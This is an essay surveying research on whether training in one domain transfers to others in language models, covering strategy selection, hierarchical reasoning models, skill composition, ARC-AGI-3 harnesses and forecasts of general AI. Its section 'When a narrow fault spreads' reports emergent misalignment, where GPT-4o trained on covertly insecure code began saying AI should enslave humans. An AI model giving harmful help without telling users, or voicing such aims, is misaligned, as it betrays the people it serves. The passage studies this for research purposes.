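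If almost any training can help a Qwen model recall MATH500 answers, then a higher score after logic training isn't good evidence of better mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorised problems in Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or in OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public. Training in other domains did little for Llama's mathematics, which fits the memorisation explanation but would also fit if Llama had learned less mathematics in pretraining.

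Memorization can't easily explain all of the gains. Yin and colleagues also averaged scores on competition exams from 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 exams took place after the model's release. Chat training raised the average from 7.7% to 11.7%, and mathematics training raised it to 14.3%.

### What carries over

The chat result suggests that the model didn't need new mathematical knowledge to improve at mathematics. It may instead have become more likely to use good methods that it already had. Cheng, Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With one training problem, the probability of strategy z on a new problem changes as follows:

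p<sub>after</sub>(z) ∝ p<sub>before</sub>(z) × [q<sub>after</sub>(z)/q<sub>before</sub>(z)]<sup>c</sup>.

Here q is the probability of the strategy on the training problem, and c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model solves problems by checking every case 80% of the time and by deriving the answer 20% of the time. Training on mathematics reverses these figures, which multiplies the probability of deriving by 4 and the probability of checking by 0.25. For a new problem with c = 0.5 and the same starting probabilities, the factors become 4<sup>0.5</sup> = 2 and 0.25<sup>0.5</sup> = 0.5. This gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for deriving and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for checking. Because these are equal, the model now uses each strategy half the time.

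The model's chance of choosing the right strategy has risen from 20% to 50% if the new problem needs a derivation, but has fallen from 80% to 50% if it needs a check of every case. The same training can therefore cause positive transfer to one task and negative transfer to another, and two models with different starting habits can respond to that training in opposite ways.

To test whether real models behave like this, the researchers compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, using 16 answers per question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers, although a larger sample might have included some of those strategies.

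Giving a model many attempts is another way to distinguish new ability from better choices among solutions it could already produce. On the 2024 competition exam, mathematics training raised the success rate for single attempts from 16% to 33%. But the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%, a difference of two problems out of 30. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, that share rose from 34% to 51%. Mathematics training therefore seems to have made some planning solutions much easier to reach, even if they weren't strictly new.

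This complicates the use of transfer as evidence for the horizontal account. In the vertical account, a coordinator chooses among known methods. If mathematics training makes a model choose better methods when it plans or writes code, its scores rise in those domains without it using any mathematical knowledge there. A supporter of the horizontal account can reply that a strategy such as "derive the answer instead of checking every case" is also useful knowledge, and that the account predicts its use in new domains.

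The content of the training seems to matter. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that training on artificial logic problems improved performance on benchmarks outside that training. Richer kinds of logic helped more, even with the same number of training steps. All of these problems should give a model practice at writing complete, correctly formatted answers, so the extra benefit of richer logic probably comes from something else, such as learning more kinds of reasoning.

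### Shared features inside a model

Test scores show only the results of transfer. Researchers can also look inside a model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as smallness or the French language.

In experiments reported in March 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, along with others that determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with that for "synonym", the model gave words like "little" in all three languages. This is good evidence of a working link, because a single change had the same effect in each language.

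The same subject can come up in any language, so languages aren't quite domains. The same research found a feature that fits the horizontal account more closely. It helped the model add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it was active both in ordinary sums and when the model was completing a reference to a scientific journal, where it had to add the volume number to a date to get the year. The model had evidently learned a piece of arithmetic that it could use in both settings.

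Shared features show that a model reuses what it has learned, but not that it learned something in one domain first and then used it to learn another. The general-learner view also predicts shared features, since pretraining on every subject at once should favour features that are useful in many domains.

Yang, Liu and colleagues found a way to predict transfer during training. Let g<sub>A</sub> be the direction in which a training step for domain A moves the model's weights, and g<sub>B</sub> the direction for domain B. A small step of size η along g<sub>A</sub> reduces the error in domain B by about η(g<sub>A</sub>·g<sub>B</sub>). If both directions have length 1 and point the same way, a step for A helps B as much as a step for B would. If they are at right angles, the step for A has no effect on the error in B, and if they point in opposite directions, it increases that error.

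The researchers used this to decide which domain a model should practise next, favouring domains whose steps agreed with those of the other domains. Average accuracy on 14 tests was up to 2.8 points higher than with a method that considered only how fast the model was learning in each domain. The gain is modest, but it means that agreement between steps helps predict which training will help elsewhere.

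How far training moves a model's internal activity is a poor guide to what abilities the model will lose. Huan and colleagues measured this movement for reinforcement learning and imitation. On mathematics questions, reinforcement learning moved the activity less than imitation did (8.5 against 19.2 on their scale), which could explain why imitation damaged other abilities. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most damage, the two figures were almost the same (36.9 and 38.2).

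### When a narrow fault spreads

Training can also transfer unwanted behaviour to other domains. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of replies that contained insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

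In one comparison, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it to use in a class about security. The broader bad behaviour almost disappeared, so the code alone hadn't caused it. The model that behaved badly seems to have learned something more like "give people harmful help without telling them", which applies in every domain.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven, with the model giving much worse answers to some questions than to others. Narrow training shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated questions. The model's activity before this training also helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. As with mathematics, the result of narrow training seems to depend heavily on what pretraining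 has already connected.

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that a change in one domain can affect distant ones. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the model generalized a tendency to behave in a certain way rather than an ability to solve problems. A malicious model can apply that tendency to any subject it already knows, but a tendency alone isn't enough to solve a logic puzzle.

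### A language model in a robot body

Controlling a robot seems very different from predicting text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

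The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. It was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second, with 43. None of the models could reliably load a dishwasher, and none put even one item of laundry in the washing machine and left it there.

Language models now compete with systems built for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in an index of robot abilities, ahead of every dedicated system. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a simulated contest in which language models beat a specialist system at following instructions and spatial understanding, but lost to it at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised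 a pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot easily with both hands. The model could apply the relevant knowledge but needed a hint first, like the people who needed one to apply the fortress story to the tumour.

The horizontal account explains these results well if the models learned about space, music and machines mostly from text and images, then used their programming ability to apply that knowledge to a robot. Code would be the common format linking knowledge to movement. But performance also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. In its own robot tests, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. In that setup, the specialized controller handles movement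 and the language model acts more like a coordinator.

### Transfer or coverage?

The robot result can't show how much transfer took place, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes would be impressive far transfer if it learned to control robots from ordinary text and code, but they might involve hardly any transfer if it had practised on thousands of simulated robots. The same problem affects nearly every claim that a commercial model has taught itself something new, because wide coverage in training looks like transfer to anyone who can't see the training data.

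OpenAI trains its models for particular kinds of work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company as saying that this earlier version of the model had "targeted training for professional environments". Broad ability alone is therefore weak evidence of transfer, though the quote doesn't show that the model had practised with robots.

Unfamiliar tests can help show whether training in one domain improves performance in others. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games without instructions, players have to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it turned the games into compact sets of logical rules. Memorised answers seem unlikely to explain this. However, a developer who knows what kind of test is coming can create many similar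 games for practice, so a game that is new to a model can still be of a familiar type. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers now need only a description of a test to build training data for it.

The experiments with reinforcement learning control the final stage of training but not pretraining, so they only partly avoid this problem. A better experiment would be to train two models from scratch on the same amount of data, leaving one subject out of both and a second subject out of only one. If the model trained on the second subject then learned the first one faster, the advantage would have come from the second subject. Such experiments are expensive, and it is hard to remove a subject completely from a large body of text. Chess, for instance, appears in novels, news reports and books about computing.

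The way developers improve models provides some indirect evidence. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes progress as piecemeal. To make a model better at a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, developers may have to find or generate a lot of data for it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng points out that people generalise to a wider range of tasks than models do, after seeing far less text.

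Companies would have much less reason to pay for all this if knowledge moved freely between domains, though they might still do so because direct training usually works better than even strong transfer. A company could reasonably train on the target domain to get the last tenth of the gain if T were 0.9, but it would need that training to get most of the gain if T were 0.1, as in the experiment on mathematics and logic.

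## Whether hierarchical structure makes AI more general

AI researchers can test the hierarchical account more directly than neuroscientists can. They can build a hierarchy into a model and then remove it, train a model to combine skills it already has, or change only the software around a model.

### A slow module and a fast one

In June 2025 researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released a small model with a hierarchy built in. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe two modules that run at different speeds. They took the idea from the brain, where higher areas combine information over longer periods. The slow module's job is to plan, and the fast module's job is to work out the details. The model solves a puzzle in five steps:

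1. An input network turns the puzzle into a list of numbers, x.
2. The fast module updates its internal state several times, z<sub>L</sub> ← f<sub>L</sub>(z<sub>L</sub>, z<sub>H</sub>, x), and tends to settle on a result. The slow module's state, z<sub>H</sub>, stays fixed meanwhile.
3. The slow module uses that result to update its own state once, z<sub>H</sub> ← f<sub>H</sub>(z<sub>H</sub>, z<sub>L</sub>). This gives the fast module something new to work from, so it starts changing again.
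4. After a few rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model reads a complete answer from z<sub>H</sub>.
5. The model either stops or goes through steps 2 to 4 again, starting from the states it has reached.

The main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, such as every enclosed area turning yellow, and has to make the same change to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. HRM has only 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples. Separately trained copies also did well on very hard Sudokus and large mazes, where language models that reasoned in words scored zero.

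Training made the slow module's activity vary in more independent directions than the fast module's. Wang and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is how much a module's activity varies in one of these directions. The ratio is 10 if the activity varies equally in ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one. It was about 41 for both modules before training, but after training on Sudoku it was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. A similar difference exists between higher and lower areas of a mouse's brain. Wang and colleagues accept that these results don't show that the difference helps the model solve puzzles.

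Better evidence that HRM's design helped is its score on ARC-AGI-1, which was more than twice that of a transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same size. But HRM had both the slow and fast modules and the ability to go back over its own answer, as in step 5, and the transformer had neither.

### Taking the hierarchy out

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, separated the effects of these two differences. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes experiments that replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, including step 5. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task. HRM also used more computing, which may explain part of the gap.

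Refining the answer mattered much more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without them, even when both had to answer in a single pass.

A supporter of the vertical account could say that step 5 is itself a higher-level process, since the model checks its work and decides whether to continue. The coordinator in the dinner-guest example also had to check whether the job was done. But when ARC Prize made the model always do 16 rounds, it scored within a few points of the version that chose when to stop. So repetition helped much more than deciding when to stop, which added only a little.

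These experiments used only ARC-AGI-1, and a hierarchy might matter more for Sudoku, which takes more planning. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five designs on grid puzzles. HRM got steadily closer to the right answer over 16 steps, but so did transformers that ran repeatedly, without separate slow and fast modules. An ordinary transformer didn't improve.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) got better results than HRM with a simpler design. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 2% on hidden puzzles.

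The smaller model still has some hierarchical structure. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), it keeps two internal states and uses the same network to update both, updating one several times for each update of the other. The result therefore suggests that the higher level doesn't need a separate module, but it isn't evidence against updating the states at different rates. More levels don't seem to help. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a version with extra states at several scales that scored 77.6% on a test where the original scored 87.4%.

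Even repetition may be unnecessary for scores like these. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after 1.5 hours of training on one graphics card. Like HRM, it had trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not on the answers it had to give.

That kind of practice explains most of HRM's score. When ARC Prize left out 560 other puzzles and trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, its score on the public test fell from 41% to 31%, so the other puzzles had helped only a little. When HRM answers, it is given the new grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned what the label means during training. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data, so it isn't general even within ARC-AGI-1.

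HRM tests only part of the vertical account, because its two modules have the same design and neither starts with a skill of its own. A planner might add more to a system that already had many different skills to organise.

### Learning to combine skills

Large language models have many skills, and researchers can test whether training teaches a model to combine them. They usually test composition, which means using the result of one skill as the input to another. Suppose a model can reverse a word and can double each letter. To do both to "cat", it has to produce "tac", keep that result, and then double its letters to get "ttaacc".

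Yuan, Chen and colleagues used tasks of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They first taught a model a set of simple functions that change strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model learned to handle pairs it hadn't practised and longer chains. It also got better at combining skills in a different task, where it had learned only the separate skills. Training the model to imitate correct answers on the same problems had none of these effects.

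The transfer to a different task is the most important result for the vertical account. It suggests that combining skills is partly a skill of its own, which a model can learn on one task and use on another, and which a good coordinator would need. The result also fits the horizontal account, since something learned in one domain helped in another, but what carried over was a way of organising knowledge.

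Other researchers have had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately, often reaching over 69% on each, but mostly failed at problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five algebra problems, where each answer fed into the next. The model could already solve such problems one at a time. It improved greatly on the chains if it had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains, but otherwise didn't improve at all.

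These results conflict less than they seem to. The models in *OMEGA* practised the skills only separately, while Yuan and colleagues' model practised combining them. Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reward. A model that has never seen chained problems may almost never solve five in a row, but it can occasionally get a chain of two simple functions right. So practising skills separately seldom teaches a model to combine them, but practising combinations can if the first ones are easy enough.

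*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with the combined tasks. For an assistant that uses software tools, using a weather forecast to decide which appointment to move is harder than looking up the forecast or changing the calendar.

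A model can get much better at solving chains of problems without getting better at linking them. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of ordinary problems, joined so that a model needed the first answer to solve the second. A model with 4 billion parameters then solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on unjoined problems. But if a model solves each problem with probability p and never makes a mistake in passing on the answer, it solves a chain of three with probability p³. Raising p from 74% to 89% would therefore raise the chain score from about 40% to about 70%. The gain may have come entirely from solving single problems better, rather than from linking them better. The model's scores on standard tests also improved, which fits either explanation.

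In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) avoided this difficulty by looking at the structure of each solution. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 40 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can work out 3 + 5 and 7 − 2 separately and multiply the results. To make 51, they might use 3 × (7 + 5 × 2), in which each step after the first uses the result of the previous one.

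After reinforcement learning, the model could break problems into parts, even with more numbers than it had trained on and in arrangements it had never seen. It learned balanced arrangements like the one for 40 first. Arrangements like the one for 51 remained much harder for it, perhaps because it writes from left to right and has to produce "3 ×" before it has worked out the rest.

### Actions that last many steps

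LeCun's hierarchical planning depends on dividing a task into useful stages, which people supplied in Meta's robot experiments. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a model trained only to predict the next step in a sequence can already represent such stages.

The researchers worked with simulated worlds in which an agent had to reach several places in order. They added a second network that could steer the first one's internal activity. This second network learned to start stretches of behaviour, such as going to a particular place, and to recognise when one stretch should end and the next begin. They then applied reinforcement learning to the choice of stretches rather than to single steps, a method they call internal RL.

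To see why this helps, suppose an agent has to visit three places in 60 moves and gets a reward only at the end. If it has a 90% chance of making each move correctly, it will complete the route about once in 560 attempts (0.9<sup>60</sup>), so it gets too few rewards to learn much. If it can instead reliably reach any of four places, and only has to choose where to go three times, it will succeed once in 64 attempts even by choosing at random.

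Internal RL learned in cases where ordinary reinforcement learning failed. This is better evidence for hierarchy than HRM provides, because the higher level made a difference that the lower level couldn't make alone. But the tasks divided into clear stages, which is where a hierarchy should help most. Tasks like writing a novel or running a business don't divide as clearly.

### What a harness adds

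Developers can also organise a model from outside, with a harness. The size of the effect is unusually clear on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, because people have tested the same models on it with different harnesses. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more moves than a typical person needs. When the test came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.51%.

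OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games in July, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's standard harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

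OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much as before. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The same model did far better with a more elaborate harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write the rules of each game as a program. The harness checked the program's predictions against what had happened in the game, and the model used the program to plan its next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% this way. If it scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran that game again with more reasoning and kept the higher score, so part of the gain came from extra attempts.

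The table shows these results beside those of newer models. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning | Harness that tests rules as programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% | Not tested |
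| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | 70.3% | 100% | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden | 49.8% | 97.5% | Not tested |

The harness behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score only gives the model access to its earlier reasoning. It doesn't set goals, choose methods or check results. Almost any long task requires memory, much as Yudkowsky's predator needs a heart, but memory doesn't direct the work. The 30-point gap therefore isn't evidence that a higher-level process makes a model more general.

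The scores at different levels of effort fit this explanation. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much it reasoned before each move. When its reasoning was preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. With the standard harness, the model probably used much of its extra reasoning to rediscover what it had already known.

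ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since it treats every company's model the same way. ARC Prize gave OpenAI this reason, according to The Decoder. The standard scores also show how much the models themselves have improved. In eight months, the best score with that harness rose from 0.51% to 81.2%, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved.

Zeng and colleagues' harness is much closer to the coordinator in the vertical account. It prompts the model to form a theory, test it and plan, and it checks the results. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 38% to 95%, which is probably the best single piece of evidence that organisation can make up for something a model lacks. That advantage disappeared quickly. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did much of the harness's work itself. It wrote out rules for the games unprompted and scored 99.9% on the hidden ones. When ARC Prize let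 it run code, it built a route-finder for one maze game, then added a program to predict where the guards would go.

Smaller models still benefit from a lot of outside help. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model running on a single graphics card. Each agent tried short series of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files it could read later. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the agents' organisation contributed.

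### Dozens of agents and one theorem

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had translated the whole argument into a form a computer could check line by line. One researcher directed the agents, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November.

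The agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the software, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof has no gaps and assumes only the three standard axioms of Lean, the program that checked it.

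The software, called Prove2Me, arranged the work as a tree. Fermat's Last Theorem was at the top, with three major results below it and thousands of smaller ones below those. Anthropic explains that the software stored each statement separately from its proof. One agent could therefore use a statement while another was still trying to prove it. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could find results they needed instead of proving them again.

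This is hierarchical integration on a very large scale, and it clearly worked. But the hierarchy was mostly a hierarchy of goals, because the same general-purpose model did the work at every level. The agents also relied on a common format, Lean, which let any agent use any other agent's result without having to trust it. That link between agents is closer to the horizontal account.

The result doesn't show that the team could do anything a single agent couldn't. Forty agents working for 11 days do 440 days' work, so one agent with the same tree of goals might have finished in a little over a year. To find out whether the organisation added ability as well as speed, researchers would have to give a single agent the same total number of tokens and see how far it got.

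Much of the plan also came from people, since the proof closely followed Wiles's. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same job. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says the result shows a great deal about what computers can now formalise but nothing about mathematics.

### Breadth or depth?

Organising a model's work from outside has produced the largest gains, and building a hierarchy into the model has produced the smallest. But most of the gains from outside organisation are in depth. The tree of theorems helped Claude get much further with one proof, but it wouldn't help with cooking a meal or comforting a friend. Zeng and colleagues' harness works on games with very different rules, which is a kind of breadth. Still, ARC Prize notes that every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite goal, and it doesn't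 regard GPT-6 Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

Keeping a model's reasoning probably helps with a wider range of tasks than either of these. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, where GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten the card game Slay the Spire. Almost any task with many steps should be easier for a model that retains its plan. This supports the vertical account's claim about working memory, but it is little evidence on whether a mind also needs something to direct it.

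Learned hierarchy has the strongest case for making AI more general, because Yuan and colleagues found that it carried over to a second task. But their evidence comes from small artificial problems, and other models have needed a lot of help to combine skills at all. A more convincing test would be to train a model to combine skills in algebra, then check whether it got better at planning a trip from a weather forecast, a train timetable and a calendar, with no more computing than before.

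## What each account predicts about generally capable AI

The four views of general intelligence lead to different forecasts about whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden, how much data AI will need to learn a new domain, how uneven its abilities will stay, and whether developers can make it generally capable just by adding specialist systems.

| View | Shape of progress | Data for a new domain | Unevenness | Are more specialists enough? |
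|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal account | Gradual at first, faster once most domains are connected | Little if it resembles a known domain, otherwise a lot | Shrinks, except in isolated domains | Only if links connect them |
| Vertical account | A jump when a good coordinator starts to work | Little if existing skills can be combined, otherwise a lot | Remains in single skills, matters less for tasks that need several | No |
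| Specialist-collection view | Gradual, one domain at a time | A lot every time | Stays large wherever data are scarce | Yes |
| General-learner view | Gradual if models already have the right way of learning, a jump if they don't | Little in any domain | Shrinks with practice | No, but the learner will produce them |

Suppose an AI has to learn 100 domains, and learning one from scratch takes 10,000 examples. A collection of specialists needs a million examples. If 80 of the domains resemble others and need only 1,000 examples each, as the horizontal account might predict, the total is 280,000. A general learner that needs 3% fewer examples for each domain than for the one before would use about 317,000. The last two totals are too close to be much help in choosing between the accounts, so it is better to compare which domains take fewer examples to learn. Links reduce the examples needed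 for related domains, a coordinator helps with domains that combine familiar skills, and a better way of learning should help with nearly everything.

In Barbey's account, general intelligence comes from how the whole brain is organised. If the same is true of machines, specialised skills alone won't produce it. A company could keep adding skills to a system without making it generally intelligent, until a change in how those skills work together made it able to do a much broader range of things.

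### Gradual or sudden?

Links could produce a jump even if they form one at a time. Suppose they form between random pairs of a great many domains. While each domain has fewer than one link on average, the links join only small groups. Above one, a single large network appears. The share of domains in it, S, satisfies

S = 1 − e<sup>−cS</sup>,

where c is the average number of links per domain. S is 0 when c is 1, about 58% when c is 1.5, and about 80% when c is 2. A few more links can therefore connect most of what a system knows. Real links wouldn't be random, though, and a lesson probably loses something at each step. If each link passes on a quarter of the benefit, a chain of three passes on less than 2%.

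Some AI safety researchers expect a much sharper threshold. They think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a computer either can or can't run every possible program given enough time and memory. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can form a workable idea of almost anything that follows rules. They can also treat many parts as one thing with rules of its own, as when they think of thousands of traders as a market.
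2. The world keeps presenting new kinds of things, so a mind that can act well anywhere needs this ability.
3. The mind also needs a way to plan with any idea it forms. Someone who hears the rules of a new game can work out tactics before playing it, without trial and error.
4. New ideas are little use without a way to plan with them, and such a planner is little use without new ideas. Abilities should therefore jump once a system has both.

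On this argument, the language models of 2023 were enormous trees of ready-made methods. A model could solve an equation with a nonsense word as the variable because it had a method that accepted any variable name, but only training could add new methods. If a later model could create its own, it would already have vast knowledge to apply them to, so the jump in capability would be large. Safety techniques that worked on earlier models might then fail with little warning.

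Critics reply that computers have been able to run any program for decades, and that giving them very general planning methods didn't make them generally intelligent. A sudden improvement also wouldn't prove that a new mechanism had appeared. If each idea leads to r further ideas on average, one idea eventually produces 1/(1 − r) ideas in total, counting itself. That is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. A steady increase in r would therefore look like a sudden leap, even though the system would only be doing the same thing slightly better.

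Advocates of the threshold took the lack of scientific breakthroughs from language models in 2023 as a sign that the models hadn't crossed it. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two more in the physics of black holes. Either models have crossed the threshold without the expected leap, or they can make discoveries without crossing it. The advocates did allow that a general mechanism might be weak at first and have little effect. That could be true, but it makes the threshold very hard to test.

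Whether progress looks sudden can also depend on how researchers measure it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments for eight AI research problems, with a separate agent always writing the code. The score measures how much computing a model saves, so a model that matches the best human expert with half the experimental computing scores 2. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so the apparent threshold shows up in only one of the two measures.

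Both trends can hold if extra computing brings smaller and smaller gains. For example, if each doubling of computing adds five points to the final result, matching a ten-point lead takes four times the computing, and matching a 20-point lead takes 16 times. A steady rise in points then means an exponential rise in computing saved.

### Progress that follows the data

Another forecast is based on the distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill already learned, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Language models may be much stronger in crystallised intelligence. They came to do very well on the SAT, an American university admissions test, while remaining mediocre at many other things, although some people had expected that an AI with human-level SAT scores would be generally intelligent.

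If models depend mainly on crystallised intelligence, they should improve fastest where developers can get suitable data. Computers can generate and check large numbers of problems in programming, mathematics and digital games. Data about running a business may have to come from AI systems already working in businesses. Medicine could be slower still, because many useful data points require an experiment on living tissue. Robotics is harder to predict, since basic physics is easy to simulate but cluttered homes are not.

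This forecast is closest to the specialist-collection view, but it doesn't require every skill to be narrow. Some learned patterns are useful in many domains, and there is no sharp line between using those patterns and reasoning about something new. Language models have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their general training text probably hasn't changed much. This is evidence against the strongest version of the forecast. Even someone who argued for taking the forecast seriously put the chance that it would greatly slow AI progress at only about 20%.

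Models can also learn from a small amount of practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This fits the general-learner view better, because a fixed collection of specialists probably wouldn't improve that way. However, the models may have learned how to improve at games by practising on other games during training.

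### Attached and integrated skills

A model could be superhuman at a skill, such as writing extremely fast code for graphics chips, in two very different ways.

A model's coding skill might be attached to it like a narrow tool. The model could use the skill smoothly and give it rough instructions, but the part that wrote the code couldn't draw deeply on the model's other knowledge. Developers could move the skill into a separate, weak model. People using that model would be slower and less practised with the skill than the original model, but would have most of the same ability.

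Or the skill might be integrated. The model would then write fast code using general abilities, specialist knowledge and strategies that sometimes work elsewhere. With a little practice, it could apply what it had learned to a very different domain, at least as well as a person with the same skill could. Developers couldn't separate this skill from the model's other abilities, so a smaller copy would either write worse code or have to be broadly capable.

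The specialist-collection view predicts attached skills, while integrated skills fit the horizontal account better. The vertical account is compatible with either. A system with only attached skills could still be very general if it had a good enough coordinator to choose and combine them.

The researcher who drew this distinction in 2025 judged that most skills of the best language models were much closer to attached than to integrated, especially skills they had trained on heavily, such as competitive programming. He saw some movement towards integration and expected much more by the time AI could do virtually all human mental work. He thought that even then AI might integrate its skills less well than people do, but could make up for this with greater knowledge and speed, and by training on far more experience than one person could have.

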